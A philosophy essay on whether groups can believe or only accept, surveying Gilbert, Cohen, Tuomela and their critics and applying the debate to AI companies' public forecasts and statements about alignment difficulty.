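# Whether Research Teams Can Believe or Only Accept, Applied to AI Developers' Stated Positions

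## Belief, acceptance and what a company's "we" can mean

People often speak of groups as having beliefs. They say that a central bank believes inflation will fall, that physicists believe they have detected the Higgs boson, or that a board did not believe the case for cutting jobs. Collective epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief in groups, asks what such sentences mean and whether they are ever literally true. Some philosophers hold that a group can believe something. Others reply that a group can only accept it, which means adopting it as a premise for deciding what to do, whether or not anyone takes it to be true. The answer matters outside philosophy because people explain what organizations do by what they believe. De Ridder argues in *Group belief reconceived* (2022) that these explanations are defective if groups have no beliefs. The answer also bears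 on blame, since lawsuits against tobacco companies, an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, seem to presuppose that a company can literally intend something.

AI companies make statements about themselves that raise the same question. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sent the White House recommendations on AI policy. In presenting them on its website, the company wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason on their own through tasks lasting days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

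That "we" has at least three possible readings. Most people at Anthropic may have expected powerful AI by then. The company may have expected it as a body with its own view, whatever its staff thought. Or the company may have adopted the date for planning and for dealing with government, without anyone needing to be convinced that it was right.

The surrounding text does not settle the matter. Anthropic credited the expectation to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the "we" drew on one person's essay. In its formal submission to the government, Anthropic (2025) was also more cautious than on the web page, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Someone can think that a thing could happen by a certain date without expecting it by then. If these sentences report a belief, it is fair to ask which one the company held. The discrepancy is less troubling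 if they record a planning premise, since a government would have to start preparing early in either case.

Forecasts like this one are claims about AI progress: how capable AI systems are, how fast they are improving, and when they will reach a given level. Companies also make claims about alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. A developer that regards alignment as ordinary engineering would probably test its systems differently, and work at a different pace, from one that regards it as a research problem nobody yet knows how to solve. Anthropic addressed both subjects in the papers it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its models might develop too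 quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

All of these are official statements, published in a company's own name. Employees also speak for themselves, sometimes much more bluntly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Neither remark became Anthropic's view merely because someone at Anthropic made it, but it is harder to say what would have made it Anthropic's view.

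The philosophers in this debate have written about committees, courts, political parties and oil companies. No published work appears to have applied their arguments to AI developers, so the analysis of those companies in later sections is new and based on the companies' own documents.

### Cohen's distinction

Discussions of belief and acceptance usually start with L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher who wrote on the subject in the late 1980s and 1990s. Gilbert and Pilchman quote his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. For Cohen, to believe a proposition is to be disposed normally to feel, when one thinks about the matter, that it is true and its negation false. To accept it is to have "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it and so to include it among one's premises when working out what to do or think in some context. One can do this without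 feeling that the proposition is true.

Cohen's example is a trial lawyer who believes that her client is guilty. In court she accepts that he is innocent, and builds every argument on that premise. Over dinner she may admit that she thinks he did it. She has not contradicted herself or changed her mind, because she adopted the premise only for her work in court.

Few later writers kept the feeling. Raimo Tuomela, a Finnish philosopher who worked on groups, objected that Cohen's feelings of belief amount to little more than the thought that something is true. Leslie Stevenson pointed out that a widow may feel that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead, and nobody would call that a belief. Belief in what follows therefore means taking a proposition to be true, with no special feeling required. (Cohen did think the feeling essential, and he denied that organizations believe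 anything partly for that reason.)

In the lawyer's case acceptance conflicts with belief, but it does not have to. *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (Engel 1998) retells an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A woman planning to build a house gets a range of estimates from plumbers and carpenters, and is unsure whether she can pay for everything at once. She takes the highest estimates as given and works out whether she could start on that basis. She does not believe the house will cost that much, and she would reason differently if someone offered her a bet on the final bill. A company that plans around an early date for powerful AI could be doing the same thing, if it thinks being caught unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon.

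Participants in the debate usually draw the contrast under six heads. Engel gives a short explanation of each.

| | Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it voluntary? | No. Nobody can believe at will that their trousers are on fire, even for a large sum of money. | Yes. One decides to accept something. |
| What does it aim at? | Truth | Utility or success |
| What shapes it? | Evidence | Practical goals; evidence may play no part |
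| Must it fit with one's other attitudes? | Yes. People should try to make their beliefs consistent with one another. | Not with one's beliefs, though one's policies of acceptance should cohere. |
| Does it depend on context? | No. A person either believes that Hong Kong is noisy or does not, on Wednesdays and Sundays alike. | Yes. One can accept a premise in court and drop it at home. |
| Does it come in degrees? | Yes. One can be more or less confident. | No. A premise is either in use or not. |

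The right-hand column is somewhat oversimplified, and Engel later qualifies it. Belief is often among the reasons for accepting something. A man who takes an umbrella because he has decided to count on rain would not have decided that under a clear sky with a dry forecast. Even the lawyer needs to deliberately accept her client's innocence only because she believes him guilty. So even if a company adopted some date for practical reasons, the people who chose it may still have had an opinion about when powerful AI would arrive, and that opinion probably influenced their choice.

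The last row of the table needs similar care. Engel, following D. S. Clarke's criticism of Bratman, argues that the house-builder really accepts a claim about how likely the cost is to exceed her estimate, and that she can get this claim only from her own degrees of confidence. If so, one can accept a probability. A hedge in an official statement, such as "could emerge as soon as", might then express a belief held with moderate confidence, but it could equally be part of an accepted premise that includes the uncertainty.

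Gilbert and Pilchman have a more general worry about the table. Philosophers drew these contrasts by thinking about individual people, so group attitudes may not fit neatly into either column. The contrasts can still be useful for groups, but a group view that fails one of the tests for belief is not automatically an acceptance.

### Why counting heads fails

The simplest reading of "we expect" is that it reports what the people in the company expect. Philosophers call this the summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Anthony Quinton gave the classic statement in 1975. He wrote that to say the industrial working class means to resist laws against trade unions is to say that all or most industrial workers mean to. Cohen took a similar line about communities and nations. The account is appealing because it needs no group mind,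 only people and their opinions. It is hard to see what more there could be to the belief of an electorate or of the passengers on a train.

Committees and companies are harder cases. Margaret Gilbert, whose *Modelling collective belief* (1987) began much of the present debate, argued that members sharing an opinion is neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to believe it.

The members of a group can all share an opinion without its being the group's opinion. If every member of a philosophy department thought it wrong to eat meat, but each kept quiet for fear of the others' reaction, it would be odd to say that the department believed it. One could also require that the members know they agree, but an example described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for that requirement. A company has a dress code committee and a telephone committee, which by coincidence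 have the same members. They all think spandex trousers are wrong for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well hold that view, but the telephone committee has no view about trousers.

The case against necessity has had more influence, and its stock example is a hiring committee. In de Ridder's version, each member has a different favourite for the job, but all of them rank Alice second. To get a decision they agree on Alice, and the committee's position is now that she is the best candidate, although every member thinks someone else is better. On the summative account, the committee therefore believes that Alice is not the best candidate even as it recommends her as the best. Most philosophers in the debate find that result unacceptable. They use the term "divergence cases" for examples like this, in which a group holds a view that few or none of its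 members personally believe.

Divergence cases can also arise without compromise. *Nonsummativism about group belief* (Pruss 2019) describes a client who hires three consultants to assess whether Alice, here a possible employee, is smart and honest. One consultant investigates whether she is smart and another whether she is honest. The leader, who investigates neither, starts a sentence and passes it round for each of the others to add her finding. The consultants may end up reporting that Alice is smart and honest although none of them believes both parts. Nobody has given way to a colleague or said anything insincere, and evidence supports each part of the answer. Large research projects divide their work in much the same way, so Pruss's example may resemble them more closely than the hiring committee does.

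Tuomela describes a communist party whose members have agreed to act, in their party roles, on the view that the capitalist countries will soon perish, although none of them personally believes it. He counts this as a "spurious" kind of group belief. Shokri, in *Group Belief*, replies that a spurious belief is not a belief and that these party members are only pretending.

Defenders of the summative account can likewise say that the hiring committee's members have accepted that Alice is the best candidate, but the committee does not believe it. In *Pluralistic summativism about group belief*, Broncano-Berrocal gives the example of a dress code committee faced with a naked king. A menacing guard asks whether the committee considers the king's clothes appropriate for dinner, one member says that of course it does, and the rest nod. If agreeing on an answer were enough for group belief, the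 committee would believe that the king's clothes are appropriate. Broncano-Berrocal concludes that we cannot choose between the theories using intuitions about examples alone.

That seems right about the word "belief". But the hiring committee still has a settled position on Alice, which its members act on and which differs from what a count of their private opinions would show. Most philosophers who deny that groups believe grant this. They dispute what kind of attitude the position is. "Group view" is a useful neutral name for it, since the term applies whether the position is a belief or an acceptance.

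### Whose agreement counts

Everyone on a hiring committee has a say, but few people do in most organizations, so in 1992 Tuomela distinguished operative from non-operative members. Operative members are those whose decisions settle the group's view, under whatever system of authority the group has. On his definition, which Shokri quotes, the operative members jointly accept the view while doing their jobs, and the other members tacitly go along with it, or at least ought to. De Ridder's example is a board of directors that determines what its company believes.

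The operative members need not carry equal weight. Broncano-Berrocal describes a group of ten in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. If two experts think a claim is true and the other eight members think it is false, the experts win by ten points to eight, and most of the operative members reject the group's view.

A defender of the summative account can also use the distinction, by counting only the opinions of the people in charge. This solves the problem of employees who have no part in the decision, but it doesn't solve the case of the hiring committee, where every member is operative and none believes that Alice is the best.

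For an AI company, it may be hard to say who the operative members are. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, describes several centres of power. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders, including the election of the other directors. These rules establish who can choose the board, but not who decides Anthropic's position on alignment difficulty, or who approved "we expect" for the website and "could emerge" for the government. The board might be responsible in one case and the chief executive with a few policy staff in another, and the company would write "we" both times.

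The employee who put the risk of extinction above 10% was probably not among them, at least when he gave that figure. If Tuomela is right, he could keep that estimate as his personal opinion and still have to defer somewhat to the company's view when he acted on its behalf. Gilbert explains this kind of obligation by joint commitment, which several people make together and none can cancel alone.

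## The case that groups can believe: joint commitment

Gilbert has been refining this idea since the 1980s, and her definition of group belief has changed. In her book *On Social Facts* (1989), which de Ridder quotes, a group G believes a proposition p if and only if "the members of G jointly accept that p". They do so when each member has "openly expressed a conditional commitment jointly to accept that p" with the others, and this is common knowledge in the group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

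In her later work, Gilbert holds that a population collectively believes p if and only if its members are "jointly committed to believe that p as a body". She still takes this approach in her essay collection *Life in Groups* (2023).

The most visible change in Gilbert's wording is from "accept" to "believe". A critic could take the older wording as an admission that group beliefs are really acceptances, and de Ridder explains it in Cohen's terms. But Gilbert had already named her proposal the "joint acceptance" model in *Modelling collective belief*, two years before Cohen's paper on belief and acceptance, so she can hardly have borrowed the term from him. Townsend (2015), in *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief*, sees a problem with the new wording too, because a person can be fully committed to believing something without yet believing it.

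Gilbert's newer definition omits the conditions about who has expressed what, which are now part of her explanation of how a joint commitment comes about. It also drops the word "conditional". In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) writes that some commentators took her to mean that each person's expression of readiness must be conditional in form, which she believes she never intended. The newer definition starts from a "population", which can be any set of people, whether or not they already form a group.

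### How the commitment works

Gilbert begins her account of joint commitment with ordinary decisions. In one example, Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. Gilbert takes the annoyance to show that a decision commits the person who makes it. Even if Sophia chose the café on a whim, she is making a mistake by walking away from it unless she has changed her mind. She ought to go there, though not in a specifically moral sense, and she can end the commitment whenever she likes because she made the decision alone.

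A joint commitment needs at least two people, each of whom must openly express readiness for it. When Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she agrees, they are jointly committed to dancing. People jointly commit to beliefs just as casually. Gilbert and Priest (2013), in *Conversation and Collective Belief*, describe typical conversations as negotiations over what the speakers will believe together. In one of Gilbert's examples, which Townsend retells, Mark forcefully asserts that a defensive war can be justified. Roz thinks no country should ever take up arms against another, but she would rather not argue and says "Yes, indeed". Either of them can now truthfully say "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable", and could do so even if Mark did not believe it either.

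A person can be ready to join a commitment to a view without agreeing with that view. Gilbert and Pilchman mention people who join because they want the discussion to end or hope to curry favour with someone powerful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, silence is often enough to signal readiness, people need not signal it at the same time, and even someone who joins under coercion is committed.

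Once people are jointly committed to believe something, they have to behave so that, taken together, they "emulate" a single believer. Żełaniec (2015), in *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, quotes Gilbert's example of John and Doris, who are jointly committed to believe that Doris will recover from an illness. Neither has to believe this privately, which would be hard to bring about on purpose, but neither may flatly tell the other that Doris won't recover. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that people who collectively believe smoking is bad are under some constraint when they light a cigarette as well as when they talk, whereas a collective belief in the big bang hardly affects daily life.

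No member can withdraw from a joint commitment just by changing their mind, as they could if each had only privately resolved to keep to the group's line. The commitment ends when the parties agree to end it, unless they have an understanding that lets one of them call it off.

Until then, each party owes the others conduct that fits the commitment, and the others have what Gilbert calls "demand-rights". If Anna and Marco are jointly committed to wait for Roberta and Marco starts to leave, Anna has the standing to tell him to stay, and to rebuke him if he goes. A robber with a gun can also demand things, but lacks this standing. Anna might still be wrong to use her right, for instance if Marco has just had bad news from home. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 161* quotes Gilbert's summary: "Each party is answerable to all parties for any violation of the joint commitment". The article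 adds that a member violates the commitment by speaking in public as though the group had no common line, but not by disagreeing privately.

Members can therefore still voice doubts if they make clear that the doubts are their own. They may say "Personally, I doubt whether p", but not simply "p is false". Sometimes they don't even need the "personally". Żełaniec cites Gilbert's case of a seminar whose members are jointly committed to believe that the notion of group rights is viable. They must keep to this view during the seminar, but if a friend raises the subject elsewhere, a member may presumably say what she thinks.

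These rights are also Gilbert's main evidence for her account. People who think their group has a settled belief feel entitled to object when a member flatly contradicts it. The summative account cannot easily explain this, since people who merely share an opinion do not owe it to each other to express it. Gilbert argues that joint commitment is the most plausible source of the entitlement, although for lack of space her 2015 paper argues this only for agreements. The entitlement could instead come from ordinary morality. Roz led Mark to expect her support, and it is usually wrong to disappoint people without warning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman uses a general moral principle of this kind to explain why some shared intentions are binding. Żełaniec also wonders whether people in some cultures are more willing than others to rebuke each other this way. If they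 are, the right to rebuke may come more from local custom than from the nature of group belief.

Critics have also called the account circular. Deborah Tollefsen, another philosopher of group minds, argues that people can commit themselves to believe "as a body" only if they already have the idea of a group that believes, which is what Gilbert set out to explain. Gilbert replies that her notion of a believing group is a technical one, defined by joint commitment, and does not appear in the analysis. People need some grasp of joint commitment before they can enter one, but they need not have a word for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it implausible that ordinary people have even an implicit grasp of anything so technical, but Bob and Lily seem to have one.

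### When one person can commit everyone

Everyone took part in all these examples. Tuomela objected that such an account suits reading groups better than corporations. IBM can presumably believe that its profits are down this year even if not every assembly-line worker has signalled a readiness to believe it as a body.

Gilbert answers that people can commit themselves in advance. When Jane tells her husband Tom "You decide where we go" and he says "Okay!", he can settle the matter for both of them. Gilbert and Pilchman call such arrangements "authorizing" joint commitments. The members of a group might be jointly committed to believe as a body whatever belief their leader expresses in a particular setting. If the leader then says in that setting that eating meat is wrong, they are all committed to believing this as a body, including any who were out of the room and don't know what the leader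 said. For corporations, Gilbert suggests that the board forms a belief in the usual way and that a convention makes the board's belief the company's. De Ridder adds that just joining a group can count as endorsing its procedure for forming views, if people understand membership that way.

A forecast could therefore bind an AI company's employees even if they have never read it. But the leader has to speak in the right setting. The Dario Amodei essay behind Anthropic's "we expect" forecast may express only his own opinion. If Gilbert is right, the forecast became Anthropic's when someone with the authority to commit the company stated it on the company's behalf. Gilbert and Pilchman acknowledge that authorizing commitments may be common but set them aside as special cases, though they are probably the normal case for company statements.

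### A team of five

Suppose Hanna leads an alignment team at an AI company, and Luis, Obi, Greta and Nils work for her. At the end of a meeting about next year's research, Hanna says, "So we think current training methods will not scale," meaning that the methods that make today's models behave as intended will fail on much more capable ones. Luis says yes, and Obi and Nils nod. Greta, who joined last week, says nothing, although everyone understands that this is the time to object. Only Hanna is convinced. Luis thinks the odds are about even, Obi thinks the claim is false, Greta has no opinion, and Nils nods only because he wants to go to lunch.

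On Gilbert's account, the team believes that current methods will fail to scale, even though it does not if we only count its members' individual beliefs. The five members therefore have to avoid contradicting the team's belief.

| What happens afterwards | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|
| Greta presents the team's plan to the company's research managers and says, "We think current methods will not scale." | Yes. She speaks for the team and need not share the opinion. |
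| Obi says at the next team meeting, "Current methods will scale." | No. Any of the others may call him to order. |
| Obi says at the same meeting, "Personally, I doubt that they will fail." | Yes. |
| Obi tells a friend over dinner that current methods will scale. | Presumably yes, even without "personally". |
| Luis plans his share of the team's experiments as if current methods will scale. | No. The commitment covers what he does for the team as well as what he says. |
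| Hanna announces, without asking anyone, that the team has changed its mind. | Her announcement changes nothing, unless the others have authorized her to decide. |
| A researcher on another team says that the claim is wrong. | Yes. She never joined the commitment. |

Suppose Obi runs an experiment and finds good evidence that current methods do scale. He can bring it to the team and propose that they drop their view. If he blurts out in a safety review that the team is wrong, the others have the standing to rebuke him, but they would do better to look at his evidence. Gilbert warned, in a passage on scientists that Andersen (2017) quotes, that a collective belief may incline someone to ignore evidence against it.

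The team's view is also not yet the company's, because Hanna and her colleagues can commit only themselves unless the company has an arrangement that lets them decide its position on alignment difficulty.

### Why call it belief?

Someone could agree with all of this and still deny that the team believes anything. Gilbert and Pilchman allow for this doubt by using the starred term "collective belief*" for whatever state a group is in when its members are jointly committed to believe something as a body. Most of their opponents accept that groups get into this state and dispute only whether it counts as belief.

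One of Gilbert's arguments is that people already describe groups as believing things. In one example, Joe meets Karen and says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and she agrees for the same reason. When Fred comes along grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her remark seems correct, whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather. Townsend observes that Gilbert and her opponents treat such remarks differently. For Gilbert, a theory of group belief has to explain, among other things, how people make and accept them. Her opponents tend to start with a theory of what belief is, and they are prepared to find that some of the remarks are false.

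Ordinary speech is some evidence that groups can believe, but people use the word "believe" loosely. In one headline that Broncano-Berrocal collects, the market is starting to believe that Elon Musk will buy Twitter, yet the traders in a market have made no commitment to each other. Gilbert has conceded since the 1990s that people ascribe beliefs to some groups that do not meet her conditions. She replies that joint commitment is the core notion and that these other uses extend it. An opponent can then ask why talk of what a committee believes is not also an extension.

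Her other argument, made with Pilchman, is that group belief should be examined largely in its own terms, because the usual contrasts between belief and acceptance come from thinking about individuals. They draw a comparison with Plato's *Republic*, where Plato asks what makes a city just before asking what makes a person just. He expects the answers to have something in common, but he examines each case largely on its own. Gilbert and Pilchman call the individual states "belief-i" and "acceptance-i", and they see no reason to expect that a group must have one or the other. They would call the group's state "belief-c" and leave it to further inquiry to determine what the two kinds of belief share.

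This is a good reply to the argument that groups cannot believe because their beliefs would not be like ours, but it does not by itself establish that groups do believe. If concepts drawn from individuals may not fit groups, then applying "belief" to groups needs as much defence as applying "acceptance", and that defence must show that belief-i and belief-c share more than a name.

Gilbert and Pilchman suggest that both might aim at truth. Gilbert (2002), in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups*, had already argued against the claim that group beliefs do not aim at truth, and Townsend quotes an example from that paper. An alliance of three states believes that bombing a country will achieve its goal. Each government now wants the bombing to stop, for reasons of its own, but their delegates do not mention those reasons when they meet. They ask whether the bombing is working, observe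 that it could just as easily have the opposite effect, and agree that it is unlikely to succeed. So the alliance gives up its belief because of a consideration that bears on the belief's truth, although that consideration moved none of its members. Gilbert regards the members' private motives as causes of the group's view, but not as its reasons.

In the same way, Nils's hunger helps to explain how the alignment team reached its view, but it is not one of the team's reasons. Those reasons are whatever the five said in the meeting about how the methods perform. This distinction seems right, but a group that is lying can also offer evidence in public, so some philosophers want a closer tie between what a group believes and what its members think is true.

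### Six strangers on a train

Gilbert also argues directly that a group view cannot be an acceptance. She starts from her critics' insistence that acceptance is voluntary. Whoever accepts something must have willed it, and nobody can accept a premise for someone else without being given the authority to do so. So if a group's view is an acceptance, the group itself must have willed it.

Gilbert and Pilchman then describe six strangers in a train compartment who have not yet made eye contact. One says, "Phew! It's far too stuffy in here," and the rest murmur their agreement. They now collectively believe, at least in a qualified sense, that the compartment is too stuffy. But they were not a group until they agreed, so no group existed to will the view, which therefore cannot be an acceptance.

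This depends on Gilbert's claim that a joint commitment turns the people who make it into a group, and she and Pilchman say they are assuming it. Understanding Society's *Gilbert on social facts* (2019) quotes her statement that "social groups are plural subjects". She defines a plural subject as two or more people who are jointly committed in some way. She does not mean that a new centre of consciousness appears in the compartment.

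Many people would say that a shared grumble about the air is not enough to make the six passengers a group. If so, the example shows nothing about group views. Others would say that the passengers were already a very loose group. Broncano-Berrocal describes several philosophers, including Tuomela, who allow that train passengers can have group beliefs of an undemanding sort. Such a belief may be a statistical summary of what the passengers think, or an opinion that all of them hold and are openly aware of holding. The example seems to require only an opinion of this second kind, since everyone finds the compartment stuffy and now knows that the others do too. If one of the six later remarked that the air was fine, the rest would be puzzled, but it is less clear that he would have broken an obligation to them.

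Someone can grant that the murmuring creates a group and still resist the conclusion. People may found a club and adopt its first rule in a single vote, and it would be natural to say that the club adopted the rule. The six passengers could likewise become a group and accept that the compartment is stuffy in a single step. Gilbert and Pilchman assume that a group has to exist before it can will anything. That is true of individual people, but they themselves warn against expecting groups to work the same way. Gilbert and Pilchman can fairly answer that they are only holding the critics to the critics' own concept of acceptance. A critic can then revise the concept and say that groups have their own way of accepting things.

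Their other example avoids the question of when a group begins, because it concerns an existing philosophy department. Its members have been in a meeting for hours. One professor says, "This meeting has gone on long enough," and the others murmur agreement. The department could have willed this view, but Gilbert and Pilchman think that it did not, because the wills of the members do not add up to the will of the group. They contrast this with an earlier moment in the same meeting, when the department was discussing its low morale. A professor who had studied athletic teams said that the faculty needed to believe theirs was one of the best departments in the world, and the others agreed. They think the department did form a will then, which was that it should have this belief.

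The two moments are hard to tell apart because the members did much the same thing in both. One professor spoke and the rest agreed. Gilbert and Pilchman can distinguish them by what the members agreed on, which was a goal in one case and a claim in the other. But a critic will answer that accepting a claim as a group is simply agreeing to let it stand, and that no separate resolution has to come first. The trial lawyer, for example, accepts her client's innocence without first resolving to accept it.

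If the two examples succeed, they show that group views need not be acceptances. Some could still be, most likely those that a group has deliberately chosen. An AI company exists long before it publishes a forecast, and its executives and board can decide what the forecast will be. Its official statements therefore resemble the department's resolution about morale much more than the remark about the stuffy compartment.

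## The case that groups only accept: rejectionism

Gilbert's critics think that every group view resembles the department's resolution about morale, because groups choose what to think. In 2002 she named these critics "rejectionists", since they reject the idea that groups believe things. Deborah Tollefsen called their opponents "believers". (Gilbert and Pilchman remark that if the rejectionists are a group, their credo is that they have no credo.)

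Rejectionists generally grant that joint commitments exist, and that people often have them in mind when they say what a team believes. But the philosopher K. Brad Wray wrote in 2001 that Gilbert had described "a species of acceptance". Rejectionism combines two claims, that group views are not beliefs and that they are acceptances. Someone could hold either claim without the other, and some of the arguments support only the first.

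### Feeling and consciousness

Cohen's argument is short:

1. Anyone who believes something is disposed to feel that it is true.
2. Organizations cannot feel anything.
3. Therefore organizations do not believe anything.

Cohen wrote that organizations can put into words what they accept or decide, but that nothing chemical or physiological can stimulate feelings in them. That seems right about organizations. Cohen's claim that belief requires a feeling is the problem, since few later writers kept it.

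In *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis*, Overgaard and Salice (2019) offer a related argument that does not rely on the feeling. Their opponents, including Tollefsen and Philip Pettit, hold that groups have beliefs but no consciousness of their own.

1. To believe a claim is to take it to be true.
2. People take a claim to be true only if they are disposed to judge it true consciously when they are awake, clear-headed and considering the question.
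3. A group without consciousness of its own makes no conscious judgements.
4. Therefore a group without consciousness of its own believes nothing.

Hardly anyone disputes that believing means taking something to be true, so the argument depends on the link with conscious judgement. Overgaard and Salice defend this link by looking for anything else that could separate taking a claim to be true from merely supposing it. Drawing out the claim's consequences doesn't separate them, because people also do this with claims they reject. Acting on the claim doesn't separate them either. In an example they take from William Alston, a military commander has no reliable information about where the enemy is but must move his troops somewhere, so he assumes that the enemy holds a nearby hill and gives the orders that make most sense if it does. A commander who was sure about the hill might give the same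 orders, but this one has no settled opinion. Overgaard and Salice conclude that belief consists at least partly in what would seem true to someone who thought about it. If a claim would never seem true to a person, however carefully she considered it, she does not believe it, just as someone who would never enjoy the taste of chili does not like chili.

Overgaard and Salice leave acceptance aside, but their commander is a good picture of what rejectionists think groups do.

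Gilbert and Pilchman would say that all this concerns individuals, and that belief in groups may work differently. Overgaard and Salice reply with a dilemma, which they illustrate with English grammar. A native speaker can hear that "Many times have I told him" is grammatical and that "the one have you" is not, usually without being able to say why. Something in her mind may represent the rule for putting the verb before the subject and guide what she says, but she does not believe the rule. If a group can believe something without any conscious judgement, simply because it has a state that represents the world and guides what it does, then the speaker's representation of the rule should count as a belief too. Anyone who denies this has to explain why the standard for belief is lower for groups than for individuals.

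Gilbert can avoid this problem because her standard for groups is stricter. It requires people who have openly committed themselves to a view and can call each other to account for contradicting it, and nothing in the native speaker's head meets that standard. The commander is a harder case for her. He could openly commit himself to his assumption and get his officers to join him, and Gilbert would then have to explain how a staff that believes the enemy is on the hill differs from a staff that assumes it.

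Gilbert does distinguish group belief from acceptance, and argued in 2002 that something other than group belief better deserves the name "collective acceptance". Hanna, who leads the alignment team of five, might have said, "Let's assume for planning purposes that current methods will not scale." Obi could then presumably have said at the next meeting that they will scale, and nobody could have objected as long as he kept to the plan. Once the team has agreed that it *thinks* they will not scale, he cannot say that they will without a qualification. So groups can both believe and accept, and their members know which they are doing. A rejectionist can answer that the team has accepted the claim in both cases, only for planning in the first and for nearly all its business in the second.

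Overgaard and Salice argue that members' conscious judgements on a group's behalf do not supply the consciousness the group lacks. They imagine a man, Jack, who consists partly of tiny people. If some of these people consciously judge that a claim is true, it does not follow that Jack believes it. And in divergence cases, no member is disposed to make the judgement.

Tollefsen concedes that groups experience nothing except through their members, but denies that this stops them from being agents. She and others rely on a distinction from the philosophy of mind. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and access-conscious if its content is freely available for reasoning and for controlling action. Minutes, reports and meetings might give a group access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Overgaard and Salice doubt that anything without experience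 could have access consciousness, since access may depend on experience or even be the same thing. How the two are related is an unsolved problem about minds in general, which the debate about groups is unlikely to solve.

Even if the argument from consciousness succeeds, it applies equally to every group. A physics collaboration that has spent years checking a measurement is no more conscious than a committee that picked an answer to end a meeting, so the argument doesn't help people decide which of the two to trust.

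Tollefsen answered the rejectionists in "Rejecting Rejectionism", one of four papers on Gilbert's proposal in ProtoSociology's *Understanding the Social II* (2003). Gilbert and Pilchman cite it for remarks in line with their own view that talk of group belief is more than a manner of speaking, even if group views lack features of individual belief. In other work, which Overgaard and Salice discuss, Tollefsen argues that when we attribute attitudes to groups, we capture "real patterns in the world". Her argument draws on Daniel Dennett, who holds that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as a rational believer.

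Tollefsen's approach makes behaviour the test of belief. The commander acts like a believer only while he is giving orders, and he would probably decline a large bet on where the enemy was, so he is a weaker counterexample to this approach than he seems. Whether an organization believes something could then depend on how much of its behaviour fits that belief. Some group views would be beliefs and others would not. This is a weaker claim than her side usually makes, but it is still incompatible with rejectionism.

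### Deciding what to think

Anthonie Meijers and Raul Hakli base their case on the will:

1. Nobody can form a belief directly by deciding to have it.
2. A group can form a view directly by deciding to have it.
3. Therefore group views are not beliefs.

Nobody in the debate denies that people can influence their beliefs indirectly. Gilbert and Pilchman describe a husband who wants to believe that his wife does not flirt with other men, and who turns away whenever a man approaches her so that he won't see any evidence that she does. Direct control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024), usually means being able to bring something about "just like that", as most people can picture a pine tree.

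Gilbert replies that group views do not come directly from the group's will, even when every member takes part willingly. In her example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe, as a couple, that their future is bright. They have now willed, as a couple, to have this belief, but they do not have it yet. One of them must still say something like "Our future is indeed bright!" and the other must agree. That exchange creates a new joint commitment, which comes from Fran's and Trudy's individual wills.

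Hakli answered in 2006 that making the new commitment requires nothing special, so nothing prevents a group from forming whatever view it wants. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that something could stop the group before it makes the commitment. Someone might interrupt the conversation, Trudy might have second thoughts, or both people might lose interest.

Hakli has the stronger argument. A man who decides to post a letter may also run into a friend or change his mind on the way to the postbox, but if he gets there and posts it, he does so voluntarily. If he decides to believe that he is rich, he can do nothing to carry out that decision except trick himself. Fran and Trudy are like the man with the letter, because they know what to do next and can do it whenever they like. If Gilbert insisted that control is direct only when no further step is needed, then groups could not directly accept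 anything either, since their members always have to say or do something first.

If Hakli is right about Fran and Trudy, and Gilbert and Pilchman are right about the strangers on the train, then group views can come about both by the group's will and without it. Gilbert and Pilchman notice the odd result that these views would be neither beliefs nor acceptances but some third thing, since beliefs can't come about by will and acceptances can't come about without it.

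The claim about individuals is also open to question, since some philosophers hold that people can believe at will in certain circumstances, such as when the evidence is ambiguous. *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* discusses "equipollent" cases, in which a person feels more drawn to believing a claim, and to suspending judgement on it, than to disbelieving it, but does not feel compelled either way. If people in that position can simply settle on believing, then a group that does the same may have a belief too. Luis, who thinks the odds that current methods will fail are about even, might be able to choose whether to believe they will. But he could not choose to believe that the team has fifty members, whereas its five members could jointly commit themselves to that claim. So groups still have a freedom that individuals lack. De Ridder, who defends group belief, amends the joint commitment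 account in response to the objection.

In *On Behalf of Knowledge-First Collective Epistemology*, Simion, Carter and Kelp (2022) criticize Hakli's 2007 version of the argument. As they present it, beliefs typically form automatically, like a reader's belief that she is reading, whereas a jury has to deliberate and agree. They reply that people deliberate too, for instance when they draw an inference or wonder whether to trust a witness. Small children and animals form mostly automatic beliefs and adults form more deliberate ones, so groups may just form beliefs that are more deliberate still.

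This is a good answer to a claim about automatic belief, but it does not address the claim about the will. However long a juror deliberates, she cannot choose which conclusion will convince her, whereas a jury can choose its conclusion, for example because its members are tired of deliberating.

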